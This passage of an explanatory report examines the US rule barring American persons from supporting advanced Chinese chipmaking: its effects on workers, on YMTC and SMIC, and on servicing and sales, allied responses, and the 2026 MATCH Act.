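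### A choice between job and citizenship

Many of the people affected were born in China, studied and worked in the United States, became citizens there and then returned to China. One semiconductor investor told Caixin that the rule left them an "inhuman" choice between their citizenship and their jobs. Gordon placed the rule in the context of the China Initiative, a US programme of investigations into scientists. The Biden administration had ended that programme in February 2022, citing a perception that it unfairly targeted people of Chinese origin.

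Changing nationality is also a serious step. Several executives said that many of their American colleagues had families and property in the United States, according to Pandaily's *Chinese American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges*. The National Immigration Administration's *Instructions on Application for Restoration of Chinese Nationality* bars anyone who regains Chinese nationality from keeping a foreign one.

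The guidance of October 28 eased much of this concern for process engineers and office staff, because most of them could keep their jobs without a licence. It came four days after the report that YMTC was asking people to leave, too late to help anyone who had already resigned.

The guidance helped service engineers and senior managers much less, because their ordinary work could still require a licence. BIS's 2023 exclusion did not cover them either, because their employers were Chinese. An American running a Chinese toolmaker could leave restricted sales to colleagues, as BIS suggested in 2023. But if advanced fabs were among the company's main customers, that meant staying out of some of its most important decisions.

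## Did the rule slow Chinese chipmaking?

The October 2022 package slowed China's chipmakers for a time, but the US-persons rule was probably a small part of the reason. If the rule worked, Chinese fabs would make fewer advanced chips, open new production lines later or discard more of the chips they make. Chinese companies might also learn more slowly after losing experienced Americans.

A rule about people is most likely to do damage by depriving fabs of the engineers who look after their machines. A production line can keep running without them, but it stops more often and has a lower yield, which is the share of its chips that work. Outsiders can often see when a fab can't add a production line because it lacks a machine, but chipmakers rarely publish their yields, so the damage from losing engineers is harder to measure.

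### Why the rule's own effect is hard to isolate

The US-persons rule came in the same package as the controls on chipmaking machines and on supplies to advanced fabs. BIS added YMTC to its main blacklist, the Entity List, in December 2022. Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines followed in 2023, and BIS revised its own that October. Meanwhile, Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School (2023) described a boom in imports in the third quarter of 2023, partly because buyers wanted to get ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls.

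Controls on parts and technology also explain more of the lost servicing than the US-persons rule does. Most of what Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell probably falls under the EAR, so those controls are the main barrier keeping the three companies out of advanced Chinese fabs. The US-persons rule restricts more than those controls do when an American works on a foreign machine or for a Chinese company, or when an American company handles a foreign-made part.

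BIS exempted Americans employed by ASML and Tokyo Electron in November 2023, thirteen months after the rule took effect, so the rule did not stop ASML's American engineers from helping Chinese fabs with its machines in 2025.

### Signs of harm

Apple dropped YMTC as a supplier after BIS announced the package, and two months later YMTC began laying off 10% of its workforce, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Neither event is much evidence about the effect of restricting American engineers. Apple's decision meant YMTC lost a customer, and the layoffs look more like the response of a company with fewer orders and fewer machines on the way than of one short of skilled people.

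The loss of American help should have hurt YMTC more than any other Chinese chipmaker. Its NAND memory needs less advanced lithography than the best logic chips but a lot of etching, in which Lam leads the world. By Fuller's figures, YMTC bought 46% of its etching equipment from Lam in 2021 and another 11.3% from Applied. The toolmakers' withdrawal in October 2022 very probably disrupted work there. But BIS was also restricting YMTC's purchases of American technology by then, so it is not possible to say how much of the disruption came from losing the toolmakers' staff.

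SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said difficulty getting "bottleneck equipment" had stalled operations, CSIS reported. Applied Materials' and Lam Research's sales to China fell for nearly three quarters after the October 2022 package, according to Fuller. This is decent evidence that the package as a whole interrupted supply.

### SMIC's 7 nm chip

In 2023 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made in Shanghai. That process is well beyond the 16/14 nm threshold at which BIS treats a logic fab as advanced. SMIC made the processor less than a year after the US-persons rule took effect, while the rule still covered Americans at allied toolmakers. So the rule did not stop a Chinese fab from running a very demanding production line. The phone doesn't show SMIC's yield, or whether SMIC would have made more chips,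 sooner and more cheaply, with American help.

Fuller blamed the licensing. A source close to the American toolmakers told him that BIS was widely approving licences for equipment, with little regard for its own technical limits. SMIC also ordered machines for its older fabs that could plausibly be used only in its advanced fab in Shanghai, and vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, ordered the spare parts to keep that fab running. One vendor was next to SMIC's Beijing fab.

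Some of the limits were badly written. Fuller found that the original American specification for one important class of lithography machine matched no existing machine. The claim about licences comes from an anonymous source, but it is consistent with Applied and Lam's heavy sales to China in the third quarter of 2023, after their slump.

By his account, BIS was much stricter with YMTC than with SMIC or CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM. The US-persons rule was the same for all three, so if SMIC advanced while YMTC struggled, the rule is unlikely to be the reason. The difference in access to machines and parts is a more likely explanation. The comparison is rough, since the companies make different kinds of chips and YMTC had also lost Apple.

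Later evidence points to continued progress, though it includes little information about yields. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that China's share of the world memory-chip market rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years, and that industry insiders thought it could double in 2025. It attributes much of this growth to CXMT. Market share doesn't show how advanced the chips are, however, and some of that memory may fall outside BIS's thresholds.

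According to the same analysis, Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make about two million pieces of its AI processors in Taiwan. Huawei would have had less reason to take that risk if SMIC could have supplied all the advanced chips it wanted. This suggests that Chinese fabs were still short of capacity, or that their chips were worse or more expensive. Either would count as a success for the controls, but again mostly for those on machines.

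### Missing licence and penalty figures

There appear to be no published figures for how many licences people have sought or received under section 744.6(c)(2), and no announced penalty for breaking it. Fuller's evidence of loose licensing concerns American equipment, so it doesn't show how licences under this section were handled.

An absence of penalties could mean that people obeyed the rule or that BIS didn't catch those who broke it. Companies pulled their staff out quickly in October 2022, which suggests that at least the large toolmakers obeyed. It is harder to guess whether Americans working quietly inside Chinese companies did, because BIS has few ways to find out who approved what there.

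### Can someone else maintain the machines?

People who favour limits on servicing say the skill is scarce and the machines need it constantly. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article about a 2026 bill to restrict such work. Some experts expect that all the tools would stop working within a year without these engineers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says only that Huawei's existing machines could be obsolete within a few years.

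ChinaTalk doubted that the fabs would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers in China to work there, and toolmakers often use Chinese subcontractors. If the toolmakers left, the fabs could hire those engineers at higher pay. Only some specialised jobs need a visitor from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

This objection counts even more against the US-persons rule than against the bill. Chinese engineers working for ASML in Shanghai were never US persons, so even in its first year the rule could remove only American specialists and managers. Some may have been very hard to replace, but they did not keep most of the machines running from day to day.

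American-made machines provide a partial test of the one-year forecast. Since October 2022, Applied, Lam and KLA have needed licences to help advanced Chinese-owned fabs. SMIC still produced its 7 nm chip, and in April 2026 the sponsors of the new bill listed SMIC, YMTC and CXMT among the companies still working to make advanced chips. A fab can evidently keep running for more than a year after a machine's maker withdraws.

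It may do so with lower yields, though, and SMIC was getting licensed equipment and parts through intermediaries, so this isn't a clean test of the rule's effect. Fuller expected a slower decline, in which strict licensing and a lack of servicing would eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm, still a level BIS set out to prevent.

Access to spare parts may matter more than access to American staff. ChinaTalk gives the example of the lasers used as light sources in lithography machines. These lasers wear out and need replacing, and they usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. The US-persons rule can do little to restrict the supply of parts, since a colleague who is not a US person can approve the shipment of a Japanese laser.

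The harm to a fab would also depend on the kind of machine. ChinaTalk judged Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level advanced chips require, although Chinese companies would struggle to make enough of them quickly. It saw no such substitute for ASML's lithography machines, whose loss could halt advanced chipmaking in China for some years. Americans are least important in lithography, since no American company makes the machines.

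### Lost sales and Chinese learning

Critics say the controls shift business to foreign toolmakers and lead Chinese companies to learn to manage without Americans. They have a point about sales. According to ChinaTalk, servicing provides up to 25% of a toolmaker's income, and ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep earning it at fabs that American companies had to leave. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the 2026 bill, complained that the arrangement "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

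Tokyo Electron can't simply take over the maintenance of a Lam machine, however. It presumably gains later, when the fab chooses its next machine and prefers a supplier that will be allowed to maintain it.

The claimed learning is harder to attribute to the rule because Chinese toolmakers were already gaining market share. By Fuller's figures, they supplied 8.5% of the deposition equipment that Chinese contract chipmakers bought in 2020 and 25% in the first ten months of 2022, a period almost entirely before the rule. The Chinese government had been promoting local equipment since the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and the October package gave it more reason to do so.

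AMEC, the Shanghai etching company, said in a marketing presentation in September 2023 that it would be able to supply 90% of the etching equipment YMTC needed once testing was complete. AMEC had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim suggests that losing the help of some of its Americans had not crippled it.

Fuller was sceptical of larger claims. Reuters had reported that Chinese toolmakers won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of 2023, but the underlying data counted machines rather than their value and left out most purchases by advanced fabs. He also noted that KLA improves its inspection machines with data from the advanced fabs that use them, while Chinese rivals that sell mainly to older fabs have much less to learn from, a disadvantage they will find hard to overcome.

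The United States also loses some knowledge of China's chip industry. According to the later CSIS analysis, American and allied companies can no longer follow the industry as closely because they have a smaller presence in China. An engineer who visits a fab every week knows a good deal about what it can do, and that information would help BIS decide which fabs are advanced.

### No ally has copied the rule

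BIS created the 2023 exclusion for people who work for American and allied companies after a commenter objected that no ally restricted its own citizens in this way. Fuller considered the exclusion one of the loopholes in the revised controls.

No ally appears to have adopted such a rule since. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of advanced machines, but in 2026 they still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including types the companies could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk. Part of the reason may be the limits in allied export laws that Wolf described. Another reason is probably that toolmakers earn so much from servicing.

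### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress have tried to close this gap by regulating machines instead of people. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bipartisan *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House on April 2, 2026. It would give allied countries that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. Those countries would have to require licences for servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, and refuse to grant them.

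If an ally didn't comply, the United States would impose the licence requirement itself. The bill would cover any item that is or could be made subject to the EAR, including foreign machines that contain any amount of controlled American content or chips presumed to be made with American technology. Almost every modern chipmaking machine would meet that test. A Chinese engineer repairing a Dutch machine for ASML would then need an American licence, although the US-persons rule has never applied to that engineer.

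ChinaTalk described the bill as making controls nearly permanent, but the text as introduced expires after five years.

European governments object to the bill's reach. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on November 30 (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said at the meeting that European controls were effective and had no leakage. His claim may be true of the sales Europe restricts, but it doesn't address the complaint about servicing, which European law still permits.

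The Dutch parliament warned Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported. The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

Congress has softened the proposed servicing terms. Baumgartner's June amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), still sought a presumption of denial for shipments to key fabs, but only a licence requirement for servicing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the version now under negotiation would also require ASML to get US permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than ban the work outright.

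The MATCH Act was not law as of December 4, 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed, as Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) also reported. If the softer version passes, Chinese fabs will lose only the servicing that the US government chooses to refuse. According to Fuller, BIS approved licences in 2023 despite its strict rules, so it might not refuse much.
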